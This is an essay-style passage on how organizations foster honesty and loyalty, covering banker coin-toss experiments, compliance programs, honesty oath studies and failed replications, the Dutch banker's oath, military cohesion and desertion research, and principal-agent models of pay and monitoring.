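A group that can teach honesty could presumably teach dishonesty too. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested this in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), with 128 employees of a large international bank. About half answered questions about their work, such as their function at the bank, while the rest answered questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with up to $20 at stake on each toss.

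Cohn and colleagues asked bankers to report how many coin tosses they had won. Bankers who had first answered questions about everyday life reported winning 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. Those who had first answered questions about their job reported 58.2%, which implies that they reported about one in six losing tosses as wins. Employees in other industries didn't become less honest when reminded of their jobs. The researchers concluded that the culture of banking weakens honesty, and suggested a professional oath as one remedy.

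Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated Cohn and colleagues' experiment with bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific. They reported in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019) that reminding these bankers of their work did not significantly increase dishonesty. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks decide whether to take part, and that those with the worst cultures may refuse. That is a reasonable objection, but the claim about banking in general still rests on employees of one bank. The first experiment may have detected something real about that employer. It doesn't establish that bankers as a profession learn to cheat, and the bankers in it who weren't reminded of their work were honest.

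### Compliance programs

Large companies employ people from many professions and from none, so they build their own systems for preventing and detecting lawbreaking by staff. Under the US sentencing guidelines for organizations, which date from 1991, an effective compliance and ethics program includes:

- written standards, and senior people responsible for them
- efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority
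- training
- auditing, and a way for staff to report suspicions without fear of retaliation
- rewards for following the program and discipline for breaking it
- a proper response when something goes wrong

Training is thus one part of a system that also uses vetting, monitoring and punishment.

The law gives firms a reason to adopt such programs. An American company can be criminally liable for what its employees do on its behalf, and federal sentencing guidelines base its fine partly on a culpability score. A company with the starting score of 5 and a base fine of $10 million would face a fine of $10 million to $20 million. An effective program takes three points off the score, which lowers the range to between $4 million and $8 million. But courts granted this reduction to only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced from 1992 to 2021, according to the US Sentencing Commission. Those figures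 leave out companies that prosecutors decided not to charge, and a good program can influence that decision. Britain introduced a similar incentive in September 2025, when large organizations became criminally liable for fraud that their staff commit for the organization's benefit, unless they had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

A company that wants the legal benefit has to convince outsiders that its program works, which it can do more easily by keeping up appearances than by making its employees honest. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec called the result "cosmetic compliance" in 2003. Hui Chen, formerly the US Justice Department's compliance expert, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argue in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018) that firms measure the wrong things, above all the share of employees who have completed their training. If 98% of staff finish an online course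 on bribery, managers still don't know whether anyone learned anything or paid fewer bribes.

Defenders of these programs reply that completion records are useful because an employee who has taken the course can't easily plead ignorance when the firm disciplines him, and that a firm can't count the bribes its staff decided not to pay. Training is also only one part of a compliance program. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports that employees made through internal systems at American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This is useful evidence for hotlines, though well-run companies may both encourage reports and break the law less. It doesn't show that completion rates measure anything beyond attendance.

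Official guidance has moved toward Chen and Soltes's position. Chen helped write the first version of the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* in 2017. Under the September 2024 revision, prosecutors consider whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. On training, they ask whether the company tested what employees had learned and evaluated the effect on their behaviour. They also look at how the company pays and promotes people, since the rest of the job can easily influence employees more than a course does. Wells Fargo warned its branch staff against opening fake accounts while giving them sales targets that many could meet only by opening some.

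Measuring how training affects behaviour is difficult but possible. A large firm could train a random half of its branches six months before the rest. Auditors who don't know which branches have been trained could then check expense claims from both groups.

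## Do oaths and moral reminders make people more honest?

A new employee can swear an oath in a minute, far less time than a training course takes. Courts ask witnesses to swear oaths, medical schools ask graduates, and governments ask ministers. Cohn and colleagues suggested a professional oath as a remedy for the dishonesty they thought they had found in banking, and by then the Dutch government had begun to require one.

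Suppose the tennis club asks its new treasurer to swear that she will spend its money only on the club. The oath might remind her of a rule that she wouldn't otherwise think about while filling in an expense claim. It might also make padding the claim harder to reconcile with her self-image, because she would be breaking an oath. She has also made a promise to the members, and many people dislike breaking promises even when nobody would find out. An oath can also create grounds for punishment. A witness who lies under oath can go to prison for perjury, while the same lie told over dinner is usually legal. Believers who swear "so help me God" may also fear punishment from a God who sees everything they do.

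If oaths work by drawing attention to the rule, reminding the treasurer of it should work as well as making her promise to follow it. If they work through the threat of punishment, an oath with no penalty behind it should do nothing.

The timing of an oath also matters. An oath taken beforehand is a promise about conduct she can still choose, whereas a signature at the foot of a completed form vouches for what she has already done. If she has lied by then, she must either correct the form or lie again. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, researchers asked online workers to report how many heads they had tossed in ten flips, and then asked 685 of them to swear on their honour that the number was true. Ninety percent swore. Of those, 12.8% had claimed ten heads, which fair tosses produce about once in a thousand tries, so nearly all of that 12.8% were swearing to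 a lie.

The 69 workers who refused the oath had mostly lied too, and 62% of them had claimed ten heads. Asking for an oath afterwards exposed some liars but didn't make anyone's report more accurate. About 18% of all the workers asked afterwards had claimed ten heads, compared with 12.9% of a group offered the oath before they reported. This suggests that swearing first prevented some of the biggest lies.

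### Two famous findings that failed

Research on moral reminders has a poor history. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked some of 229 students to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others to list ten books they had read in high school. They then gave all the students a page of number puzzles. Students who had to hand in their work solved about three puzzles, whichever list they had written. The rest could cheat, because they kept the puzzle page and reported their own scores. They claimed an average of 4.22 solved puzzles after listing books but only 2.77 after recalling the Commandments, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

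The researchers proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that recalling the Commandments made this harder. The paper became one of the most cited in research on deception. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with help from the original researchers. Across 19 laboratories and 4,674 students, those who could cheat claimed 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the Commandments than after listing books. The difference could easily be chance, and it was in the opposite direction from the original result. Laboratories with more religious students didn't get a clearly different result.

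However, there may have been little cheating in the replication for a reminder to reduce. Among students who listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more puzzles than those who couldn't. Even so, the replication leaves no good reason to believe the original result.

The second finding did more damage, because governments acted on it. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Ariely and two colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. They ran two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total, and a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 more miles than the others. This looked like honesty, because drivers who admit to more miles can expect to pay more.

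All five original researchers and two others tested the effect again in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). Their six new experiments, with 5,794 people, found no benefit from signing first. One repeated an original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. A British local authority had also moved the signature on a real form, with no significant effect.

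Kristal and colleagues also found that the two groups in the insurance data had average odometer readings more than 15,000 miles apart before the experiment began. Dividing thousands of customers at random would almost never produce such a gap. In August 2021 the bloggers at Data Colada showed that the data were fabricated. For example, about as many customers seemed to have driven 45,000 miles as 15,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Mazar's note on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers comment on papers they wrote together.

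Neither failure shows whether oaths work. People who list the Commandments aren't promising anything, and the signing experiments mostly compared two positions for the same declaration. Kristal and colleagues said they were making no claim about oaths in general.

### Comparing 21 oaths

The best evidence on honesty oaths comes from Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They compared 21 oaths, which 44 expert researchers had proposed and selected, with no oath. The 21,506 participants, in Britain and the United States, earned money by sorting numbers online and then reported their income. The experimenters took 35% of the reported income as tax and gave it to the Red Cross. Participants could under-report without being punished, so the experiment tests the effect of an oath's words alone.

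Ten of the oaths significantly increased the average share of income people declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, 31.3% of the 953 people who took no oath were dishonest, compared with 18.5% of those who took the most effective one. The share of tax lost fell from 22% to 11.6%.

The basic oath was "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study." The most effective version replaced "in this study" with "when reporting my final income from the sorting task." The second most effective stated that misreporting was forbidden. Other wordings that worked presented honesty as all-or-nothing, or pointed out that lying would leave less money for the Red Cross.

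Loftier wordings generally did worse. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) lists "I am an honest person" and "Honesty fosters trust in society" among the oaths that failed, along with statements about the guilt a liar would feel. Oaths may still work through self-image, even though direct appeals to it failed. Almost everyone already thinks they are honest, and someone who slightly underreports her income can probably keep thinking so after signing a vague declaration. That is harder after she has promised to report that particular income correctly.

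There is less evidence that promising another person to be honest works. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which pools seven studies, reports that an oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth, while commitment to a partner made no significant difference. People who felt more committed to their partner even reported slightly higher results. But participants may see a partner in a game as someone to cheat with, so this doesn't directly test a promise to tell someone the truth.

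Oaths seem to work better against lies that harm other people. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced lying from 56% to 41%, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. The reduction was much larger for lies that hurt the other player than for lies that benefited both players.

Neither the experts nor laypeople predicted which of Zickfeld and colleagues' oaths would work best, although the experts came closer. An organization that words its oath to sound as solemn as possible may therefore choose badly. Typing out the oath instead of ticking a box strengthened two of the oaths, including the best one, but made no difference on average. Oaths worked slightly better when taken immediately before people reported their income than when taken before the sorting task, but this difference was not statistically significant, according to IESE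 Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*.

The share of cheats was almost 13 percentage points lower with the best oath than in the comparison group, a gap too large for luck to explain in groups of roughly a thousand people. Choosing the best of 21 oaths does exaggerate its effect somewhat, because the top result was probably due partly to luck. The researchers also compared every oath with the same 953 people, so if that group was unusually dishonest, all the oaths would look better than they are. Nearly three-fifths of the cheating remained even with the best oath.

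The game can't show how people behave when they have more to gain. All the cheating in the experiment cost the Red Cross about $930, or around 17 cents for each person who cheated. Participants also swore only minutes before they could lie, whereas a treasurer may face her first real temptation months after taking an oath. Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that it is hard to generalize from the game to real tax evasion. British taxpayers who file their own returns already tick a box declaring that they have given honest information, so the practical question in their case is whether better wording would help.

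### The Dutch banker's oath

After the financial crisis, the Netherlands required senior financial executives to take an oath from 2013, and all bank employees have had to take one since 2015. Employees swear or promise, among other things, to obey the law, keep secrets and put the customer's interests at the centre when weighing them against other people's. An independent foundation enforces the rules of conduct that go with the oath. Its disciplinary bodies can reprimand bankers, fine them up to €25,000 or bar them from banking for up to three years.

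*Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (DutchNews.nl, 2016) reports that Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers interviewed 800 bankers and found that two-thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it. The minister replied that those who broke it would face disciplinary proceedings and could look for another job.

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, measured bankers' behavior by sending 51 trained actors to 201 branches of two large banks between August 2019 and March 2020. Each actor posed as a customer who wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car but had €12,000 in savings and no plans for that money. A Dutch consumer institute recommended that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could pay for the car from savings. A loan would cost the customer more in interest but would benefit the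 bank.

All the advisers had sworn to put customers' interests at the centre. At a third of the branches, the customer just asked for advice, and 46.3% of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than using savings. At another third, the customer first mentioned having heard about the banker's oath and asked what it was for, and that share was 29.9%. At the rest, the customer asked how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath. The share there was 35.8%, not significantly different from the share among advisers who got no reminder.

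These professionals gave real advice without knowing they were being studied, so the results are better evidence about working life than an online game. A similar undercover test of an ethics training program at a Dutch bank had found no effect. But Weitzel and Kirchler tested a reminder, not the oath. Every adviser had sworn it, so we can't tell from the study how unsworn advisers would have behaved. They suggest that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests. They may be right, but the results for the two kinds of reminder differed by only four advisers out of 67 in each group, which could easily be chance.

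The experiment also can't separate the effect of the oath from the threat of sanctions. A customer who asks about the banker's oath might remind the adviser of his promise, but she might also sound like someone who knows where to complain. To find out which matters, researchers could have some customers mention the promise and others mention the disciplinary board.

### Doctors and officeholders

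Medical oaths are much older, but researchers face the same problem in studying them. Robert Orr and colleagues found that 98% of American and Canadian medical schools administered an oath in 1993, up from about a quarter of American schools in 1928. This leaves too few unsworn graduates for a useful comparison. The wording varies between schools, and much of it resembles the lofty general statements that did badly in the tax game.

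These oaths are also mostly enforced indirectly. A medical board can strike off a doctor who sleeps with a patient, but it acts under its licensing rules and could do the same to a doctor who had never sworn an oath. If fear of losing her licence makes a doctor behave well, the oath doesn't add to that fear.

Oaths of office work in much the same way. Prosecutors charge a corrupt minister with taking bribes, not with breaking his oath. The Fourteenth Amendment to the American Constitution is an exception. It bars from office people who swore as officials to support the Constitution and later engaged in insurrection. The ban applies only to people who took the oath, and it deters a former official only if he still values the right to hold office.

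Governments have also used oaths to screen people, which is risky because refusing to swear can be a sign of honesty. England's Test Act of 1673 required officeholders to swear allegiance and to reject a central Catholic doctrine. The law kept out Catholics who took their beliefs seriously but let those willing to lie keep their posts.

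## How do armies instil loyalty, and to whom?

Soldiers swear oaths too, and from 1934 German soldiers swore obedience to Hitler by name. But few officers would rely on an oath to keep a frightened man in his trench. Running away may save his life, and in the noise and smoke his commanders can't tell whether he is firing or lying flat. Armies therefore spend months trying to give recruits a reason to stay.

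Loyalty means making sacrifices for particular people or a particular cause. A soldier might be loyal to his country, its laws, his regiment or the nine other people in his squad. Most of the time these loyalties require the same actions. When they conflict, his choice between them may determine whether prisoners and civilians live or die.

### Turning a recruit into a soldier

Armies start by vetting applicants. The Canadian Armed Forces, for example, use a 75-item personality questionnaire. Applicants can fake their answers, and *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* cites research suggesting that they mostly fake conscientiousness, emotional stability and extraversion.

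Basic training separates recruits from civilian life. They live in barracks, wear the same clothes and see little of their families, so the approval of instructors and fellow recruits comes to matter more to them than the approval of old friends. According to a summary of Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, boot camp breaks down a recruit's civilian status and builds a military identity, which the army reinforces with rewards and punishments.

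Shared hardship is supposed to attach recruits to the group. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found in 1959 that women who had gone through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group rated a dull discussion more highly than women who had joined easily. Recruits who have been cold and exhausted together may value their platoon for the same reason.

Drill once taught musketeers to load in unison so that they could fire in volleys. Armies still use it because it makes obedience habitual, and perhaps because moving in time makes people feel closer. Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath reported in 2009 that students who had walked in step cooperated better in a later game, though only 30 people took part in the walking experiment.

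Badges, flags and regimental histories extend a recruit's loyalty to people he has never met. They also give him something to be loyal to if his friends die.

When one recruit leaves a locker open, the sergeant may make the whole platoon run. Collective punishment gives recruits a reason to correct each other when no instructor is present. It can also teach them to hide a friend's mistake from the sergeant, because everyone is punished if he finds out.

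Finally, the army assigns the soldier to a small unit whose members depend on each other for their lives. This partly solves the problem of hidden action, because the men beside him can see if he is hiding in a ditch when a general can't.

### What nine months in the army changed

Jackson and colleagues studied German men who had to choose between nine months of military service and a civilian alternative. Before they served, the men who chose the military were already less agreeable, meaning less warm and cooperative, than those who chose civilian service. A researcher who compared the two groups only afterwards would therefore have wrongly attributed this difference to the army.

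To deal with this, the researchers matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians whose personalities had been similar beforehand, and tested everyone again two years later. Both groups had become more conscientious, less neurotic and more agreeable, as young adults generally do. Alex Fradera's *Be all you can be* (2012) reports that only agreeableness differed between the groups. It rose by 0.32 standard deviations among the civilians and 0.21 among the soldiers. The soldiers were still less agreeable four years after that, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man*, although few of them had seen combat.

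Matching can only remove differences that researchers have measured. The men in the comparison group had also spent their service in civilian work, much of it caring for sick or elderly people, which may have made them kinder.

Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, could not confirm the result in a more representative German sample, where agreeableness hardly changed in either group. Their sample of 129 men was too small to rule out a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. They also found that men who chose the army were already about 0.3 standard deviations less agreeable before they served. In both studies, the difference in agreeableness before service was larger than any difference that service made.

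Neither study measured loyalty. A man could finish training with much the same personality and still have acquired a squad he would die for.

### Did German soldiers fight for their comrades?

The German army kept fighting long after it had any real hope of winning the Second World War. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, Shils and Janowitz (1948) drew on prisoner interrogations and captured documents to argue that Nazi convictions contributed very little to this. In their view, a soldier fought on as long as his primary group, the squad or section he lived in, gave him companionship and respect. Few men deserted while the squad held together. Leaflets attacking Hitler had little effect because most men were not fighting out of loyalty to him.

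Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016) describes a wartime article in which Peter Weidenreich, also using interrogations, attributed German soldiers' loyalty to a mixture of comradeship, fear, good leadership and faith in Hitler.

The historian Omer Bartov objected in *The Eastern Front* (1985) and *Hitler's Army* (1991) that most of these primary groups could not have survived. By the end of March 1942, German forces in the East had lost about 1.1 million men killed, wounded or missing, roughly a third of their average strength, and infantry companies suffered worst. Yet the army held together after the squads were gone, so Bartov argued that loyalty to the squad could not be what kept soldiers fighting. He attributed the army's cohesion to a combination of Nazi indoctrination and savage discipline. German military courts had some 15,000 soldiers executed in the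 Second World War, compared with 48 in the First.

Defenders of the primary-group thesis can reply that strangers under fire become close in days, so a squad can lose most of its members and re-form. Soldiers may also have followed a norm of comradeship that applied to whoever was beside them. In *The Rise and Fall of Comradeship*, the historian Thomas Kühne describes a meeting at which German students asked veterans why they hadn't simply deserted, a question the old men scarcely understood.

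Bartov seems right to reject the claim that long friendships sustained the army in the East, but his objection doesn't show that ideology replaced them. Shils and Janowitz relied on prisoners, many of them captured in the West, who had good reason to play down their Nazism to Allied interrogators. But it is also hard to separate what men believed from what they thought they should write using the letters and propaganda that Bartov relied on.

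### Liking one another and doing the job

Researchers now distinguish social cohesion, in which members of a group like one another, from task cohesion, a shared commitment to the group's goal. A surgical team can have strong task cohesion even if its members don't want to socialise. In Vietnam, some American patrols agreed among themselves to avoid the enemy and radioed in false positions, which was loyal to each other but collusion from the army's point of view.

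*A quantitative integration of the military cohesion literature* (Oliver et al., 1999) combined results from 39 military samples. Cohesion correlated at 0.40 with group performance and 0.20 with individual performance. These figures don't separate the two kinds of cohesion, and because they are correlations, they don't show whether cohesion improves performance or results from it.

In 1994, Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper analysed 49 studies of many kinds of group. They found that commitment to the task accounted for the link between cohesion and performance, while liking among members added almost nothing. Success also seemed to increase cohesion more than cohesion increased success. However, a larger meta-analysis by Daniel Beal and colleagues in 2003 found that liking, commitment to the task and pride in the group were each related to performance.

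According to the Palm Center (2006), a study for the US Army attributed the army's early success in Iraq partly to close bonds between soldiers. MacCoun, Kier and Belkin (2006) replied in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation In Combat?* that task cohesion, not social cohesion, determines how well units perform. Defenders of the study answered that it had examined why soldiers keep going in danger, not how well they fight.

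Both sides may be right, because why soldiers keep fighting and how well they fight are different questions. A soldier can stay in a firefight for the sake of his friends without shooting more accurately. Commanders who want effective units would still do better to give soldiers difficult work to do together than to worry about whether they get along.

### Who deserted in the American Civil War?

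Desertion records add to what soldiers say about their motives in interviews, because they show what soldiers did when they could leave. Soldiers in the American Civil War often could, since pay was low and irregular and punishment was weak. Roughly one Union soldier in ten deserted, and the army executed 147 men for desertion.

In *Cowards and Heroes*, Costa and Kahn (2003) used the service records of more than 30,000 white Union volunteers in 303 companies. Each company had about a hundred men, usually recruited from one area. They measured how much the men in each company differed in birthplace, occupation and age. They estimated ideology from signs such as enlisting early or coming from a county that voted for Abraham Lincoln, and morale from how well the war was going.

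The make-up of a soldier's company, his ideology and his morale all predicted loyalty, but the make-up of the company mattered more than the other two. Men were less likely to desert from companies whose members resembled one another. However, men were not assigned to companies at random, and those who enlisted alongside people like themselves may already have been less likely to desert.

It's also unclear how much of the loyalty was affection, since men from the same town would have to face one another's families after the war. The American Prospect (2009), reviewing Costa and Kahn's later book, reports that deserters from areas that had opposed Lincoln in the 1864 election tended to go home and stay, but for those from areas that had supported him, the odds of moving away after returning nearly tripled. Some soldiers may therefore have stayed at the front partly to protect their reputations.

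Local ties could keep soldiers in the army or lead them to desert, depending on what the soldiers wanted. The sociologist Peter Bearman found in 1991 that Confederate soldiers from North Carolina deserted more often if their companies came from a single locality. As the war went badly, these men put their home county ahead of the Confederacy and left together.

### Brothers in Libya

*Brothers in arms* (Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 179 members of four rebel battalions from Misrata towards the end of the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. It measured identity fusion, a gut feeling of being one with a group. Each man chose from pictures of two circles, one for himself and one for the group, that overlapped by different amounts. Choosing complete overlap counted as fusion.

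Among frontline fighters, 99% were fused with their families and 97% with their battalions. When they had to say which bond was stronger, 45% chose the battalion, compared with 28% of men who had driven ambulances or repaired vehicles. Hardly anyone (1%) was fused with ordinary Libyans who had supported the revolution without joining a battalion.

Combat may have created these bonds, but the University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms ‘bond like family’* (2014) points out that men already inclined to bond with the battalion may have been more likely to go to the front. The bonds may also fade, as *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* concludes.

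In *Devoted actors*, a reply to the Libyan study, Atran, Sheikh and Gomez (2014) argued that fighters also risk their lives for a cause. American soldiers in Vietnam told interviewers that the cause of democracy was a joke, but they admired the Viet Cong for believing in something. Research among fighters in Iraq, including Kurdish Peshmerga and captured members of Islamic State, supports this. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* found that those most willing to sacrifice themselves put their most cherished values ahead of both their group and their family. So the idea that soldiers fight only for their friends is too simple, at least for volunteers in ideological wars.

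Bonds between comrades can outlast belief in the cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) quotes a former Algerian insurgent who had wanted to quit because "we were becoming animals". He stayed because two of his cousins were in the group and the other men had become like brothers. Good Authority reports that commanders in Misrata also told a researcher they had been reluctant to join later fighting over an airport. They joined after airstrikes killed 70 Misratan fighters, saying they had no choice.

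### When comrades come before the law

In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp told the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. The battalion had about 500 reserve policemen from Hamburg, many of them middle-aged, with little military training. Trapp offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to the task. About a dozen stepped forward.

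Others dropped out once the shooting had begun. But the historian Christopher Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot carried on, and together they killed about 1,500 people. Nobody was forced to take part, and those who refused suffered no serious punishment.

Browning attributes much of this to conformity, though he also discusses obedience and draws on Milgram's experiments. Loyalty made refusing look selfish, because a man who stepped out left his share of a horrible job to his comrades. He also had to go on living among them in occupied Poland. Most of those who refused said they were too weak, which avoided suggesting that the others were doing wrong.

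Browning relied on interrogations of 210 of the men in the 1960s, when they were suspects or witnesses in a murder investigation. They had strong reason to talk about pressure and say little about hating Jews. Daniel Goldhagen used the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because they thought it right. Comradeship can't explain why anyone chose Jews as victims, but it can help explain why men who disliked the shooting went on with it.

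Refusal was possible in the regular army as well. In 1941 a battalion commander in Belarus ordered his three company commanders to have the Jews in their areas shot. One of them, Josef Sibille, refused and came to no great harm. Another, Friedrich Nöll, stalled at first and then complied, although he knew that military law allowed him to refuse a criminal order (Kühne, 2010).

The Brereton report (2020), from a four-year Australian military inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan, covers both unlawful killings and soldiers' silence about them. It found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, none in the heat of battle. Credible information is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. Some patrol commanders had reportedly told junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers then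 placed weapons or radios beside the bodies to make the dead look like combatants.

A junior soldier had usually spent years trying to get into the regiment, and his patrol commander could end his career there. Reporting a killing also meant betraying the people who protected him on every mission. Once he had shot a prisoner himself, he had his own crime to hide. The inquiry found no evidence that senior officers knew about the killings, which suggests how well a close group can keep secrets from its supervisors. Rumours reached the army's leadership partly through Samantha Crompvoets, an outside sociologist it had hired to study special forces culture. Soldiers told her things they hadn't reported to their superiors.

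Troops outside elite units are also reluctant to report their comrades. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

Training may make soldiers more willing to report comrades who mistreat civilians. In 2007 and 2008, an American brigade combat team in Iraq held ethics discussions based on film clips and led by the soldiers' own commanders. Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011) compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%, and the share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 14% to 5%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the soldiers may have learned which answers their commanders wanted. Because their own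 leaders were asking them to report comrades, soldiers who did so could see it as loyalty to the unit.

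## Can pay and monitoring make a self-interested agent reliable?

An army has months to change what a recruit cares about, but most employers have a few days of induction and then rely on paying people and checking their work. Economists who study pay and monitoring usually assume, pessimistically, that the agent cares only about money and comfort. If these tools can make even that agent reliable, an organization can manage with much less loyalty and conscience.

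### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided the cost of relying on an agent into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring. The agent may spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that she won't do harm or will pay for it if she does. Despite this spending, some of her decisions will still differ from what the principal would have wanted, and Jensen and Meckling called the cost of those differences the residual loss.

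Suppose the tennis club pays an accountant £300 a year to inspect its books. The treasurer pays £50 for a policy that compensates the club if she steals. She also hires a roofer because he is pleasant to deal with, although he charges £100 too much. The total agency cost is £450. A second inspection that cost another £300 and prevented only the £100 overcharge would leave the members worse off, so a sensible principal tolerates some disloyalty.

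A principal can pay for results instead of inspecting the agent's work, but results depend partly on luck, so the principal also rewards and punishes luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that any extra information about what the agent did, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. If building costs rose everywhere last year, for example, the club should compare its treasurer's repair bill with other clubs' bills before blaming her.

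Companies often ignore this advice. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper for the Nobel prize that Holmström shared, many chief executives earn more when their whole industry has a good year. Pay depends less on this kind of luck in companies with a dominant shareholder, perhaps because that shareholder has a strong reason to scrutinize the contract.

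### How large should the bonus be?

Economists have a standard model for deciding how much of an agent's pay should depend on results. Take a saleswoman whose employer sees her sales but not her effort, *e*. Her output is effort plus noise, where noise stands for everything she can't control, such as the weather or a rival's prices. Three quantities describe her situation:

- her wage, which is *a* + *b* × output, where *a* is fixed pay and *b* is the bonus rate
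- the cost to her of making the effort, which is *c* × *e*² / 2, so that each extra hour is harder than the last
- the cost to her of an uncertain income, which is *r* × *b*² × σ² / 2, where *r* measures her dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise

One more unit of effort earns her *b* and costs her *c* × *e*. She increases her effort until the two are equal, so she chooses *e* = *b* / *c*. Fixed pay doesn't affect this choice. It only has to be high enough for her to take the job.

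The employer will have to compensate her for both effort and risk, so the best bonus is the one that leaves the most for the two of them to share. That total is output minus the cost of effort minus the cost of risk. Raising *b* slightly adds (1 − *b*) / *c* to the value of her work, after allowing for her extra effort, and adds *r* × *b* × σ² to the cost of risk. The total is highest when these are equal, which gives

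*b* = 1 / (1 + *r* × *c* × σ²)

With *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, the results are as follows.

| Variance of the noise | Best bonus rate | Effort | Total gain to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

A large bonus motivates her at little risk when sales follow effort closely, but when sales are mostly luck, it makes her income so unpredictable that she will want a much higher average wage to accept it. Beyond some point, the extra work isn't worth that higher wage. With a variance of 2 and a bonus rate of 1, the total would be −1.5, so the two of them would be better off without the deal. Under the best contract for a job with noisy results, she therefore works less hard than the employer would require if he could see everything she did.

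The model also gives the value of better monitoring. Reducing the variance of the measurement noise from 2 to 0.5 raises the total from 0.10 to 0.25, so the employer should pay up to 0.15 for the improvement.

In principle, a cleverer contract can work better than this one. James Mirrlees showed in 1975 that the principal can sometimes get almost perfect behaviour by threatening a terrible penalty for results so bad that an agent who worked properly would hardly ever produce them. Few legal systems would enforce such a contract. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives another reason to prefer a constant bonus rate. A saleswoman who earns a lump sum for reaching a monthly target can push sales into the next month once she has met the target or knows she will miss it. If every sale earns the same bonus, she gains nothing by delaying it.

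The evidence that employers follow the formula is mixed. Some studies find that chief executives have weaker incentives when their performance is harder to measure, while others find no relationship or the opposite one. The predicted pattern can be hidden because people who don't mind risk choose risky work and accept risky pay. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini found this among tenant farmers in Renaissance Italy, and the pattern appeared once they accounted for who grew which crops.

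### When a bonus does harm

The saleswoman in the model has one task and can't fake her sales, but few real jobs are like that. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) considered an agent who divides her attention between several tasks, some of them hard to measure. A teacher can drill pupils for a standardized test or encourage their curiosity. If her bonus depends only on test scores, she loses money for every hour she spends on curiosity.

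In the starkest version of their model, she cares only about the total time she works, not how she divides it, so she puts all her time into whichever task pays best. The school could restore the balance by paying equally for both, but it can't measure curiosity. So if curiosity is essential, the best bonus for test scores is zero, even if the tests are perfectly accurate and she doesn't mind risk.

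The case for weak incentives assumes a little of the good will that strong incentives are supposed to replace, and a strict cynic would reject that assumption. Holmström and Milgrom suppose that people like working up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed salary does some work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the school asks. A teacher who disliked every minute of work would do nothing useful on a fixed salary.

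Field experiments confirm that people shift their effort toward what they are paid for. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites one in Chinese factories, where piece rates raised output but lowered quality. In another, teachers who earned bonuses for test scores spent more time on test preparation but showed little sign of teaching better.

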